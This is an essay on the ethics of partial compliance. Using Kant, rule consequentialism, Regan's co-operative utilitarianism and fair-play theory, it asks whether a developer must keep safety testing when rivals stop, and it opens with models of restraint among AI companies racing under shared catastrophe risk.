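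Neither assumption holds in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026). Three AI companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, each company spends 50% of its computing power on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06% and the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one company cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%.

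That is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Gan correctly concludes that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all, but the company is one of three, so 27% is not far below its proportional share. Most of the benefit also does not depend on how the rivals react. In Gan's model, each company contributes a third of the total hazard when all spend the same share on research, so the chance of catastrophe would be about 61% even if the rivals had not slowed down.

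Rivals may also speed up. With three companies, a small amount of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. Gan's inputs are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's risk, so the comparison between one company and three is more informative than the percentages.

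What happens after the first company finishes can matter even more. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading project pauses for twelve months to work on safety while a follower races. If the danger ends once one project finishes development, the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%. If the leader gives its spare computing power to customers instead of using it for safety work, the risk in the first case is 71%.

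A firm that is behind can reduce risk less by holding back than the leader can. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research advances. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold, so the leader reduces the immediate risk by pausing, at least until its rival overtakes it, but the firm that is behind does not. In the equilibria Fudenberg and Koh focus on, two firms that care only about profit both race if the hazard is low and both hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels, either pattern can persist. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that stops holding back can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

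*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that because a catastrophe would hit every player equally, the prospect of one doesn't affect any player's decision whether to wait, so even an enormous one deters nobody. But this holds only if waiting doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe. In Gan's model, a company that speeds up makes a catastrophe more likely, and so does the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. So a selfish player's reason to hold back, much like a benevolent player's, depends on how far its own restraint lowers the risk.

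### "It makes no difference" and "someone else will do it"

In some of these cases A can truthfully say that its compliance would make no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in 1975 and distinguished true thresholds from harms that are too small to notice. In his example of the second kind, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat bowls of beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice one bandit's theft, but the whole village goes hungry. It would be absurd to excuse the bandits, since each has stolen as many beans as one bowl held. Glover therefore holds each of them responsible for a share of the harm.

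This reply works for additive dangers, where A does contribute a share. It doesn't show that A achieves anything by guarding its product against a criminal who will use D's instead. Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If A skips the tests along with D and E, the three together leave the criminal an easy target. But Parfit's view is less demanding if testing is described as a contribution to a joint good. On Schwenkenbecher's summary in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, people ought to contribute if they think that enough others will, and A knows that D and E won't. So whether A ought to test depends on whether skipping the tests counts as taking part in a harm or only as failing to join in preventing one.

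Shelly Kagan's reply, published in 2011, relies on uncertainty. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 25, so that 24 purchases out of 25 have no effect and the other makes the shop order another crate. A customer who can't tell which purchase that will be has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore that the shop orders one more, just as if there were no threshold.

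A can reason the same way about the laboratory that needs three customers. If A thinks each of the other four has an even chance of staying, there is a 37.5% chance that exactly two will stay and that A's custom will decide whether the laboratory closes. Staying is then worth 37.5% of 1.5 points, or about 0.56. If A thinks each of the others has only a 10% chance of staying, this falls to about 0.07 points. In the weakest-link case, the expected effect is zero if A can see that D and E have stopped and will not start again. Kagan's reply is therefore strongest when A doesn't know what the others will do, and it doesn't help when they have openly and finally refused.

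Kagan also argued that if many small acts together cause a noticeable harm, at least one of them must make a noticeable difference. Julia Nefsky objected that this does not follow when the harm has no sharp boundary. Björnsson (2014), in *Essentially Shared Obligations*, gives the example of a city whose residents cause a severe water shortage by using too much. There may be no particular litre that turns an ordinary shortage into a severe one. If so, a resident can't calculate the chance of using that litre.

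Nefsky's own account, from 2017, distinguishes helping from making a difference. An act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it, as long as the result might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. Someone who pours a pint of water into a tank for a thousand thirsty people helps relieve their thirst, even though nobody would notice if the tank held a pint less. Similarly, A helps keep the laboratory open by using it, as long as it is unsettled whether enough developers will do so.

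If all the others have left for good, A can no longer help in this sense either. Nefsky's account also leaves open how much A should pay to help when its help changes nothing, especially if the same money would certainly prevent injuries elsewhere. The account explains why contributing need not be pointless, but A would need a further argument to justify spending millions.

A related excuse is that someone else will do it. Under the displacement formula, this excuse works if A's tests drive away all its users and they all move to a product as dangerous as A's would have been without tests, because the tests then prevent no injuries. If even a quarter of the users stayed with A, their risk would still fall from 2% to 0.5%. The excuse is more convincing when A is deciding whether to sell a dangerous product at all, because a rival can then take over the entire market. A still has to show that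 the rival would sell as much of it, as soon, and to the same people.

### Duties that several parties hold together

If none of the five developers has ever tested, each may be right that its own test would do nothing to stop the criminal. Yet together they could easily remove the danger. The legal philosopher Donald Regan pointed out that people can each do the best they can, given what the others do, and still produce a bad result together. Some philosophers conclude that the five have a duty as a group that none of them has individually.

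In Björnsson's example, Alice, Bertha and Claudia live around a lake. The solvent they use when they paint their boats is killing the fish, and the fish will survive if at least two of the three women stop letting it into the water. Alice can't save the fish if Bertha and Claudia both carry on, and the fish will survive without her help if they both stop. In either case, it is hard to say that Alice has a duty to save the fish, but many people would say that the three of them do.

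Björnsson explains this with a general account of obligation. Roughly, someone is obliged to do something if they would do it, in a normal way, if they cared as much as we can reasonably demand. The same can be true of several people together. If all three cared enough about the fish, enough of them would stop polluting, so they share the obligation even though they are not an organisation and have never agreed on anything.

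In one variation, each of the three knows that the other two refuse to stop. In another, each also knows that stopping alone would kill the fish sooner, because a small drop in pollution would put them under more stress. Björnsson thinks that in both variations no individual has a duty to stop, and that in the second each may even have a duty to carry on. The three still have a shared duty to stop, because people can't get rid of an obligation by being unwilling to fulfil it.

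The other developers' refusal can thus release A from having to make a useless contribution, but it doesn't release the five of them from their duty to close the gap. Björnsson adds that if a group is more likely to achieve something important when its members know who is willing to contribute, each has a pro tanto duty to make its own willingness known, which it can do with an explicit offer or a modest first contribution. Meanwhile, A could tell D and E that it is ready to test for misuse if they are, which takes far less work than running the tests alone.

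Schwenkenbecher starts from a real accident in which a motorcyclist was trapped under a burning car. None of the passers-by could lift the car alone, but together they lifted it and saved him. One of them might have reasoned that it was worth lifting only if enough others did, and that otherwise the best thing was to call an ambulance. Schwenkenbecher contrasts this with "we-reasoning", in which a person first asks what the group could best do together and then works out their own part in it. She argues that people often ought to reason in the second way. On her account two or more people have a joint duty, all things considered, if each of them, being conscientious,

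1. has reason to believe that the joint option is morally best,
2. has reason to include it when working out what to do,
3. has reason to derive their own part from it, and is able to, and
4. has no overriding obligation, is not unduly burdened, and is capable of succeeding together with the others.

Other people's unwillingness can defeat such a duty by giving someone good reason to believe that they are on their own. But Schwenkenbecher adds that if the problem is pressing enough, a conscientious person must first try to win the others over. The effect of a refusal also depends on how many people the task needs. One refusal is enough to defeat a task that needs everyone available, as the misuse tests do. When more people are available than the task needs, some can refuse without ruining it, which is why the laboratory can survive without D and E.

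Some philosophers reject joint duties and recognise only each person's duty to contribute or to help organise the group. The drawback, as Schwenkenbecher says, is that nobody then has a duty to free the motorcyclist. Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, argues that groups do have obligations, and that these are sometimes needed to explain their members' duties. The disagreement need not change A's decision. On either view, A can have a duty to approach D and E, and can be allowed to drop the misuse tests if they refuse. The views differ mainly on whether the five have also failed together.

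The developers may also misjudge one another. In another version of the lake story, each of the three thinks that the fish will die whatever she does, but stops polluting because she wants no part in killing them, and the fish survive. If all five developers tested their products simply because they owed it to their own users, they could also leave the criminal no gap to exploit, even if each believed that the others had given up.

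If the fish die, the three are to blame together. Björnsson notes that this may mean that each of them cared too little, or only that there was too little concern in the group as a whole, in which case one of them may have cared enough. A developer could say in its own defence that it had cared enough if it had offered to test and D and E had refused, but not if it had never asked them.

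## Duties derived from imagining that everyone complies

Under some moral theories, A's duty depends on what would happen if everyone acted on the same rule, or on whether A could will that everyone did, rather than on what A's own tests achieve. The duty rests on imagined compliance, so it seems not to matter that D and E have actually stopped testing.

### Kant's universal law test

Under Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law (1785), people should act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to be universal laws. A maxim is the policy behind an act, including its circumstances and purpose. To test a maxim, a person imagines a world in which everybody acts on it and asks whether they could consistently will that world while acting on the maxim themselves. In Kant's best-known example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he never will. If everybody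 short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not get a loan by making one.

A developer, D, might adopt a policy of skipping safety tests to reach customers before the developers that run them. If every developer skipped the tests, none would gain a lead by doing so. D's plan works only because others run the tests, so it fails Kant's universal law test much as a false promise does.

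However, the result depends on how one describes the policy. If D skips the tests simply to save money, it could still save money in a trade where nobody tested. A Kantian would then need a second kind of inconsistency, which Kant uses to argue for a duty to help others. He argues that people who may need help themselves cannot will a world in which nobody gives it. Similarly, the people who run D drive cars and take medicines, so they can hardly will that nobody check such products for serious dangers.

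Neither version depends on predicting what the others will do. D can't justify skipping the tests by pointing out that A, B and C will keep running them, and A can't skip the tests to save money just because D and E already skip them.

### Hooker's rule consequentialism

Rule consequentialists choose rules by their consequences and then judge acts by those rules. The best-known recent version is Brad Hooker's. As stated in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (Hooker and Fletcher 2008), it holds that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if 90% of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. A later formulation, quoted in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard 2022), replaces 90% with "the overwhelming majority" and gives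 some priority to the well-being of the worst off.

Any good lost in teaching a code counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives an example in which a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people accepted it, but teaching the demanding code would lose 7 units and teaching the simple one would lose 1. The simple code is therefore better by 1 unit.

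Hooker chose 90% acceptance as a compromise. If everyone accepted the rules and kept them, there would be no use in teaching rules about punishment. The figure has to be low enough that the code needs rules for dealing with people who reject it, but high enough to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everybody. If each of five developers independently had a 90% chance of accepting a rule, at least one would reject it in 41% of such groups, and at least two would in 8%. So the best code has to cover situations like A's, even though they would be fairly rare.

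That code would very probably require developers to look for serious dangers when the cost is reasonable. In the earlier figures, the tests were worth their cost even after D and E left the laboratory. On Hooker's theory, A would therefore have to keep testing after D and E stopped, and would have to test even in a trade where nobody ever had. Hooker qualifies the rules to discourage free riding, so that nobody owes kindness or self-denying restraint to people who refuse to show the same in return. Like Hobbes's argument, this qualification would let A stop sharing its lists of known dangers with D, but A would still have to test.

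The code also requires people to prevent disasters, even by breaking its other rules, until their sacrifices add up to something significant. Hooker imagines ten people who have fallen off a ship and ten on deck who could each throw a lifejacket. If nine of those on deck do nothing, the tenth must keep throwing. Hooker and Fletcher stress that the code, unlike Liam Murphy's principle of fair shares, does not limit what people must do for others to what each would have to do if everyone helped. So on this theory, other people's failure to comply can make a duty more demanding. Hooker limits the sacrifice because teaching a more demanding rule would be too burdensome, though *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) argues that this reasoning sets no such limit where human extinction is at stake.

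### The ideal-world objection

If every country gave up its weapons, all of them might be safer, but a country that disarms alone may be invaded. Derek Parfit raised a similar problem about pacifism in *On What Matters* (2011). He objected that one of Kant's formulas can require people to act in ways that make things go very badly, for no good reason, because others are not acting the same way. Philosophers call this the ideal-world objection. In *The ideal worlds objection* (2024), Rumbold lists rule consequentialism, one of Kant's formulas and T.M. Scanlon's contractualism among its targets. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it.

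Testing can have the same problem. If all five developers test, nobody can leave A for an untested product. But if enough of A's users switch permanently to more dangerous products from D and E, A's testing causes more injuries than it prevents.

The objection can be set out in four steps:

1. These theories choose a rule by asking what would happen if everyone, or nearly everyone, followed or accepted it.
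2. The chosen rule tells people to act in the same way whatever others actually do.
3. Acting in that way can be disastrous when few others do.
4. People should not act disastrously merely because it would be best if everyone acted that way.

The fourth step is true, but some rules have a better justification. Hooker and Fletcher point out that we expect people to keep certain rules, such as the rule against killing the innocent, however badly others behave. For these rules, ignoring other people's conduct is an advantage in a theory. The duty not to expose one's own customers to avoidable danger looks similar. Disarmament is different because much of its purpose is a result that countries can only achieve together. Testing to close a gap that a criminal could find in someone else's product is different too.

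Hooker's disaster rule is a reply to the second step, but it applies only when a great deal is at stake. It lets a country keep its weapons if it would be invaded after disarming. If A spends $1 million a year on misuse tests that achieve nothing because D and E leave the gap open, the waste is not a disaster, so A would need some other exception to be free to stop.

### Changing the level of acceptance

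The philosopher Michael Ridge objects to the first step. Rules chosen for a world where 90% of people accept them may work badly in a world where only 60% do. Moral preaching, in his example, is arrogant when nearly everyone already has good values but may be a necessary evil when many people don't. Hooker and Fletcher reply that if preaching would do enough good without too great a sacrifice, Hooker's ordinary rule about doing good for others already requires it. Ridge prefers a variable-rate theory, in which the best rules are those with the highest average expected value across all levels of acceptance.

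The misuse tests from the earlier example reduce risk by 1.5 points only if all five developers run them. Suppose that each developer's tests cost the equivalent of a 0.1-point reduction in risk, and that developers that reject the rule never test. The table compares a rule to always run the tests with a rule to run them only if all the other developers do.

| Developers that accept the rule | "Always test" | "Test if all the others do" |
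|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.2 |

The two rules are equally good if everyone accepts them. Averaging over different levels of acceptance favours the conditional rule. Hooker's own method also favours it, at least before counting the burden of teaching the rules. If each developer has a 90% chance of accepting the rule, the conditional rule is worth 0.59 points and the other 0.44. Hooker's theory can therefore make some duties conditional without Ridge's amendment. The table assumes that when all five developers accept the conditional rule, they start testing.

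Choosing the code with the highest average value can also select a harmful one. In Hooker and Fletcher's example, one code is worth 100 at every level of acceptance. Another is worth −10 when 1% or 50% of people accept it, but 323 when everyone does, so it is chosen with an average of 101. People in a society where half accept the second code would then have to follow it, even though it does harm there. Hooker and Fletcher also expect Ridge's theory to require enormous sacrifices from people whose neighbours do almost nothing for those in need. If they are right, a variable rate would not necessarily lighten A's burden when D and E leave.

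Holly Smith noticed in 2010 that a code's value depends on more than how many people accept it. If 90% of people accept a code, its value also depends on what the other 10% do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. D might reject the trade's tests because it prefers another good method or because it does not care who gets hurt, and these cases call for very different rules. Smith also considered judging each code at the level of acceptance where it does the most good, but concluded that this version failed too. Some rule consequentialists now avoid choosing a level and ask which code it would be best to teach to everyone, given that the teaching will partly fail.

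### "Test if enough others test"

Developer A could also make its maxim conditional: "I will test if at least two other developers do, and otherwise I will not." Kant's test does not obviously rule this out, since all five developers could act on this maxim and keep testing.

But Parfit saw that conditional maxims make the test too easy to pass. If all five follow A's maxim and all test, the maxim's second half never applies, so its content makes no difference. A could replace it with "otherwise I will sell whatever I like and hide the dangers", and the imagined world would be the same. Parfit proposed also asking whether people could rationally will that any other number of them act on the maxim. A would then have to defend its exception by what happens when it applies.

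A has no good defence for skipping tests for ordinary accidents, because those tests prevent injuries whatever the others do. It does have a good defence for skipping misuse tests if the others won't run them. A rule that passes would tell A to test for accidents regardless, and to test for misuse if the others will too. A blanket rule of "test if enough others test" would not pass, because it would let A skip the accident tests whenever too few others test.

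Parfit later revised Kant's formula more thoroughly. In the version that Nebel (2012) quotes in *A Counterexample to Parfit's Rule Consequentialism*, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. In *Responses* (2017), Parfit claims that the revised formula succeeds, but only because it supports rule consequentialism. A Kantian who accepts this has to answer the same questions about exceptions as Hooker does.

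Adding exceptions may make rule consequentialism empty. If rule consequentialists add an exception wherever breaking a rule would do more good, their rules require exactly what act consequentialism requires, which is whatever act has the best consequences. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that long lists of exceptions are hard to teach, tempt people to cheat, and leave others unsure what to expect. A single exception, excusing developers from misuse tests unless enough others run them, mostly avoids these problems. But a developer that would save money by skipping the tests may be tempted to decide that too few others are testing. A good rule would state how many are enough and let developers check whether that many are testing, perhaps by requiring each to publish its results.

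Even a rule that specifies a clear number can lead to two different outcomes. If all five developers follow the rule "test if at least two others do, and otherwise don't", either all five test or none does. Everyone complies perfectly in both cases, and nothing in the rule favours the better one.

### Regan's puzzle

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, shows how general this problem is. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other. The numbers are the total good that results:

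| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If both push, each has done the best thing possible given the other's choice. The same is true if neither pushes, because either of them would reduce the total from 6 units of good to 0 by pushing alone. Both then satisfy act utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances, yet together they produce 4 fewer units than if both had pushed. Selfishness can't explain the loss, because Whiff and Poof want the same thing, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, whose interests conflict.

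A theory based on imagined full compliance goes wrong in another way. Because the best pattern is for both to push, it requires Whiff to push even when Poof won't, which produces 0. Changing the rule to "push if and only if the other does" avoids this result, but both can then comply by doing nothing.

Regan also considers rules that give the two people different parts. Suppose that testing has the same payoffs for A and B as pushing does for Whiff and Poof. One ideal rule is that B tests whatever A does, and A tests if B does. If both follow this rule, both test. An equally good rule is that A tests whatever B does, and B tests if A does. But if A adopts the first rule and B the second, each waits for the other and neither tests, although either rule would have led both to test if both had adopted it.

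Regan proves that no theory concerned only with which acts people perform can solve the problem completely. It cannot guarantee that those who satisfy it, however many there are, will together do the most good they can given how everyone else behaves. Regan's remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, also prescribes a way of deciding. Each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences possible, given the behaviour of those who are not. In outline, each should:

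1. be ready to take part in a joint effort,
2. find out who else is willing and able to take part,
3. find out what the rest are doing, and how they would respond to what the group might do,
4. work out the best plan for the willing group in those circumstances, and
5. carry out their own part of it.

The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar in 1936. He thought that before adopting a useful practice that people don't generally follow, a person should ask whether it would do enough good if only conscientious people followed it.

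If Whiff and Poof are both willing, they push and produce 10. If Poof refuses, Whiff has nobody to cooperate with and should not push the button, which still produces 6. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a lifeboat that takes two people to launch, where a lone volunteer can only stand and wait.

When only A, B and C out of five developers are willing to test, they should choose the best plan for three, rather than act as if all five were testing or give up because two are not. The best plan depends on the danger. Each should test its own product for ordinary accidents. All three should keep using the shared laboratory, since it closes with fewer than three customers. If all five products contain the same component, one of the three should test it for everyone, and the other two could help to pay. They should drop the misuse tests if D and E will never run them, but run them if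 D and E would join in after seeing the other three start.

The second step is the difficult one, because A's willingness may depend on B's, which may depend on A's, and this looks circular. Regan constructs a decision procedure to show that the circle is avoidable in principle, but admits that it would be very hard to apply in most real cases. In practice, the three could tell one another that they are willing. If A and B each wrongly assume that the other is unwilling, the laboratory closes even though enough developers wanted to keep it open. If A wrongly assumes that C is willing, it may pay for a joint test that never takes place, so it also matters how sure A needs to be of the others' willingness.

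### The theorem of the second best

According to the economists' theorem of the second best, when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, it may no longer be best to meet the others. So even if it would be best for all five developers to comply, four may not be the next best number, and a step towards five may not be an improvement.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate this with an example from the philosopher David Estlund. A patient in pain can take pill A, which cures the pain but causes even worse nausea, and pill B, which prevents the nausea. The best treatment is both pills. If pill B is unavailable, taking pill A alone is closer to that treatment than taking neither, but it leaves the patient feeling worse. The payoffs for Whiff and Poof have the same pattern, with a total of 6 if neither pushes, 0 if only one does, and 10 if both do.

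A safety norm can have two parts that work like the pills. Suppose the five developers have always published the faults they find in shared components and fixed the faults that others publish. If D and E stop fixing faults, each fault that A publishes may show criminals how to attack D's and E's customers. A would follow more of the norm by continuing to publish, but might do more harm than by telling only B and C.

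The theorem does not show that partial compliance is generally worse than none. When the risk is of ordinary accidents, every developer that tests makes people safer, so A can't excuse itself by citing the pill example. To be excused, A has to show that its own compliance would do harm, or no good, in the actual circumstances.

Imagining full compliance can still help to measure how much worse others make things by not complying. Kugelberg and Stemplowska suggest using full compliance as a benchmark when deciding whether anyone owes compensation. In the accident example, D and E's refusal adds 2.9 points to the risk.

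Imagining that everyone complies may also settle what the developers can demand of one another. May (2021) argues in *Why Strict Compliance?* that members of a genuinely cooperative scheme are accountable to one another for keeping its rules, and so must work out those rules on the assumption that everyone will keep them. On this view, the rule that A holds D to should not make allowances for D's refusal to follow it. A may be right to stop publishing faults that D will not fix, and still be entitled to demand that D fix them.

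## Fairness when others do not do their part

If A secretly stopped testing while B and C carried on, B and C could complain even if A's product never injured anyone. They would be paying for tests that maintain customers' trust in the trade, while A benefited from that trust without paying for tests. This complaint is about fairness between developers. It raises the questions of whether other people's restraint can create a duty that ends when they stop, and whether those who still comply have to do more because the rest do less.

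### The principle of fair play

In 1955 H.L.A. Hart proposed that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, those who have followed the rules have a right to the same from anyone who has benefited. The political philosopher John Rawls gave a fuller statement of this "principle of fair play" in 1964, which Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes and examines. On Rawls's version, a person has a duty to do their part if:

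1. there is a just and mutually beneficial scheme of cooperation,
2. the scheme yields its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates,
3. cooperating takes some sacrifice, or at least restricts people's liberty,
4. a person who knows that the others will cooperate can share in the gains without doing so, and
5. the person has accepted the scheme's benefits.

Simmons takes the first condition to mean that the scheme must already be active, not just that it would be a good idea or that people would join if somebody started it. Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, reaches a similar result by asking when a rule exists. On this account, people must treat the rule as a requirement and recognise it, either by practising it or because a higher rule makes it valid, as in a legal system. An informal norm has no higher rule to make it valid, so it exists only if people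 practise it. The duty of fair play therefore depends on people practising the norm, and it gives A no reason to go first in a trade where nobody has ever tested.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that free riding is often harmless, as when one more passenger travels without a ticket. The others can still object that the free rider claims a privilege while relying on everybody else not to claim it. When nobody contributes, nobody is relying on others in this way. The entry raises the possibility that a group could bring a catastrophe on itself without any member having wronged another. This would not describe the five developers, because the injuries would fall mainly on their users.

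Simmons rejects the requirement that the scheme be just. Even partners in a crime can cheat one another, and someone who gains from an unjust scheme may owe a share of its burdens proportional to that gain. The injustice can still be a stronger reason to oppose the scheme.

### Receiving a benefit and accepting it

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, objected in 1974 that the principle would let people force debts on one another. In his example, some residents of a neighbourhood find a public address system and draw up a rota that gives each adult one day a year to run it. For 138 days they play records, read the news and tell funny stories. The resident whose turn comes next has sometimes opened a window to listen, but would rather have had no broadcasts than give up a day. Nozick thinks this resident has no duty to take the turn. Similarly, he thinks a gang has no right to demand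 payment for books it has thrown into people's houses.

Simmons replies that the principle binds only people who accept a benefit, which means either trying to get it and succeeding, or taking it willingly and knowingly. Suppose Jones angrily refuses to help dig a neighbourhood well, but every night he takes water from it that nobody will miss. He never consented to the scheme, yet he clearly owes a share of the work. The broadcasts are what Simmons calls an open benefit, one that people cannot avoid without considerable inconvenience. People accept an open benefit only if they know that it comes from a cooperative scheme, do not regard it as forced on them, and think it worth what they must contribute in return.

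This lets off some people who look like free riders. Simmons imagines Willie, who enjoys his neighbours' tidy gardens but would rather live somewhere ugly than spend his free time gardening. Simmons accepts that Willie owes nothing and says anyone who feels otherwise is mistaken.

National defence is a harder case, because residents receive it whatever they do. In *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, Klosko (2004) argues that people can owe something for such benefits without accepting them. The benefits must be worth what people contribute and indispensable to a satisfactory life, and the scheme must share its benefits and burdens fairly. Nozick's broadcasts are not indispensable in this way. Klosko holds that the duty to contribute to defence comes from receiving it, not from the fact that almost anyone would choose to contribute if they had to choose.

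Cullity (1995), in *Moral free riding*, goes further and does not require the benefit to be indispensable. In his example, everyone who fishes a polluted lake agrees to stop polluting it and help clean it up, except one man, who says he never asked for the benefit and will carry on as before. Cullity thinks the man is being unfair in the same way as someone who rides a tram without a ticket, because each relies on other people's willingness to contribute to something worth contributing to, and makes an exception of himself.

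A follower of Nozick would say that the fare dodger deliberately takes a ride, while the fisherman takes nothing. Cullity answers that passengers with tickets deliberately take a ride too, so the taking can't be unfair by itself. The unfairness doesn't require an intention to ride without paying either, since a passenger may board expecting to pay a conductor and decide to keep quiet only when none appears. Nozick's followers therefore need to explain what taking adds to the unfairness, though such an explanation may exist.

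Cullity's principle is that people act unfairly if they receive a scheme's benefits without meeting its requirements, provided that:

1. they would gain on balance from the others' participation even after paying the cost of their own,
2. it would not make practically everyone worse off to treat these requirements, and all others that fairness puts on a par with them, as binding, and
3. they are not raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

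The second condition excludes debts like those in Nozick's examples. Suppose elves repair the shoes a man left outside his house and send him a reasonable bill. If he had to pay, everyone would have to pay for any unrequested service that was worth its price, and trade would become chaotic.

### Whether D is free riding on its rivals' tests

Suppose each developer's testing raises every other developer's yearly profit by $3 million, because customers keep buying this kind of product when they hear of few accidents. Testing by A, B and C then adds $9 million a year to D's profit. If D rejoined the shared laboratory, its share of the $15 million yearly cost would be $3.75 million. D would still be $5.25 million a year better off than if nobody tested, leaving aside any sales it lost by releasing later.

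D therefore seems to meet Cullity's first condition. It probably meets the others too, since a general duty to support such safety schemes would not ruin commerce, and D left to save time and money rather than to make a moral protest. On Simmons's account, D has accepted the benefit if it knows where customers' trust comes from and thinks that trust is worth the burden of testing. It could avoid this conclusion only by sincerely preferring a trade in which nobody tested, as Willie prefers an ugly neighbourhood. Klosko's argument is less useful against D, because a company's sales are hardly indispensable in the way physical security is.

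Whether D is acting unfairly also depends on what the other developers are trying to achieve. Cullity counts only the benefits that participants aim at. If the fisherman finds treasure inside one of the lake's newly healthy fish, he owes the others nothing for it. Similarly, if A tests purely to protect its own users and D happens to profit from the resulting calm, D owes A nothing for that profit. But if the developers also test to protect the reputation of the whole trade, D is free riding on their joint work. The shared laboratory is some evidence of a common aim. C's wish to avoid faulty products because they are bad for business is weaker evidence, since C may be thinking only of its own sales.

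D would rely less on its rivals' reputation if it told customers that it no longer tests. Customers who then bought its product for its low price would not be trusting in A's care. But disclosure alone would not make D's conduct fair, because a passenger who openly admits to having no ticket is still dodging the fare. D would also still benefit if its rivals' record kept the public from giving up on such products.

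The lists of known dangers are a simpler case. If D reads the lists that A, B and C share but adds nothing to them, it is behaving like Jones at the well. Tosi denies that Jones breaks a duty of fair play, because the well has no rule for admitting newcomers who are willing to contribute. D can't use that defence, because D belonged to the scheme for years.

Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, argues that the principle of fairness covers some artificial agents, including corporations and governments. Finley makes an exception for schemes that only put right a harm. If a city cleans up pollution that has been drifting over a neighbouring city, the neighbours benefit but owe nothing. This exception does not seem to cover D. Even if A's tests only stop A from damaging D's sales, D, unlike the neighbouring city, can do the same harm in return, because its untested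 product can damage A's sales.

### How much compliance keeps the duty alive

Rawls's second condition would limit the duty of fair play to schemes that need nearly everyone to cooperate. The misuse tests are an extreme case, because they achieve nothing against a criminal who can identify the least guarded product unless all five developers run them. When D and E stop running the tests, that benefit disappears, and so does any duty of fair play to keep producing it.

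Simmons sees no reason to limit the principle to such schemes. Suppose a neighbourhood bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although half the households could water theirs without affecting it. The rule is inefficient, but a member who ignores it still takes advantage of those who obey. Simmons offers this example to refute the legal philosopher M.B.E. Smith, who argued in 1973 that failing to cooperate is unfair only if it deprives another participant of benefits. The member who secretly waters does seem to be acting unfairly. A scheme can therefore still bind its members after some have left, as long as it still works.

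It must also still be worth joining. The table applies Cullity's first condition to A. Each tester is worth $3 million to each of the others, and the laboratory's users share its cost. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Other developers that test | A's gain from their tests | A's share of the laboratory | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.5 | −4.5 |
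| 0 | 0 | 15 | −15 |

A still has a duty of fair play to keep testing after D and E leave. If B leaves too, A would lose more by taking part than it gains from C's tests, so stopping would no longer be unfair to C. A would still owe the tests to its users, because their $7.5 million cost to A is less than the $10 million in expected injuries they prevent. Fair play therefore requires A to use the laboratory only while at least three developers share it, and the duty of care requires it only while at least two do. A developer on its own would still have to run any cheaper test that was worth its price.

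Cullity makes a further adjustment for partial compliance. Suppose the fishermen have to stop using a chemical that is poisoning the fish, and several do, but the fish would die without small amounts of it. If a man goes on using a little, those who keep the rule can't accuse him of free riding, because he benefits more from those who break it than from them. Similarly, if the trade's tests took so long that customers would have lost interest without D's early release, A, B and C could not claim that their restraint had preserved demand.

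When a scheme collapses, some members can still owe others for past work. On Nozick's rota, the person whose turn comes last has benefited from almost a year of other people's broadcasts before doing any work. If people could owe something for the broadcasts, that person would owe a great deal on the final day. Developers that test every year do their share as they benefit from the others' work, so A would owe B and C nothing for the past if all three stopped together.

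### Who can complain, and about what

Hart held that people owe the duty to the members who cooperate. B and C can therefore complain if A stops testing, but D and E can't, because they have stopped too. B and C could presumably also release A from the duty, for example by letting it skip a year of testing after a fire, but they can't release A from what it owes its users.

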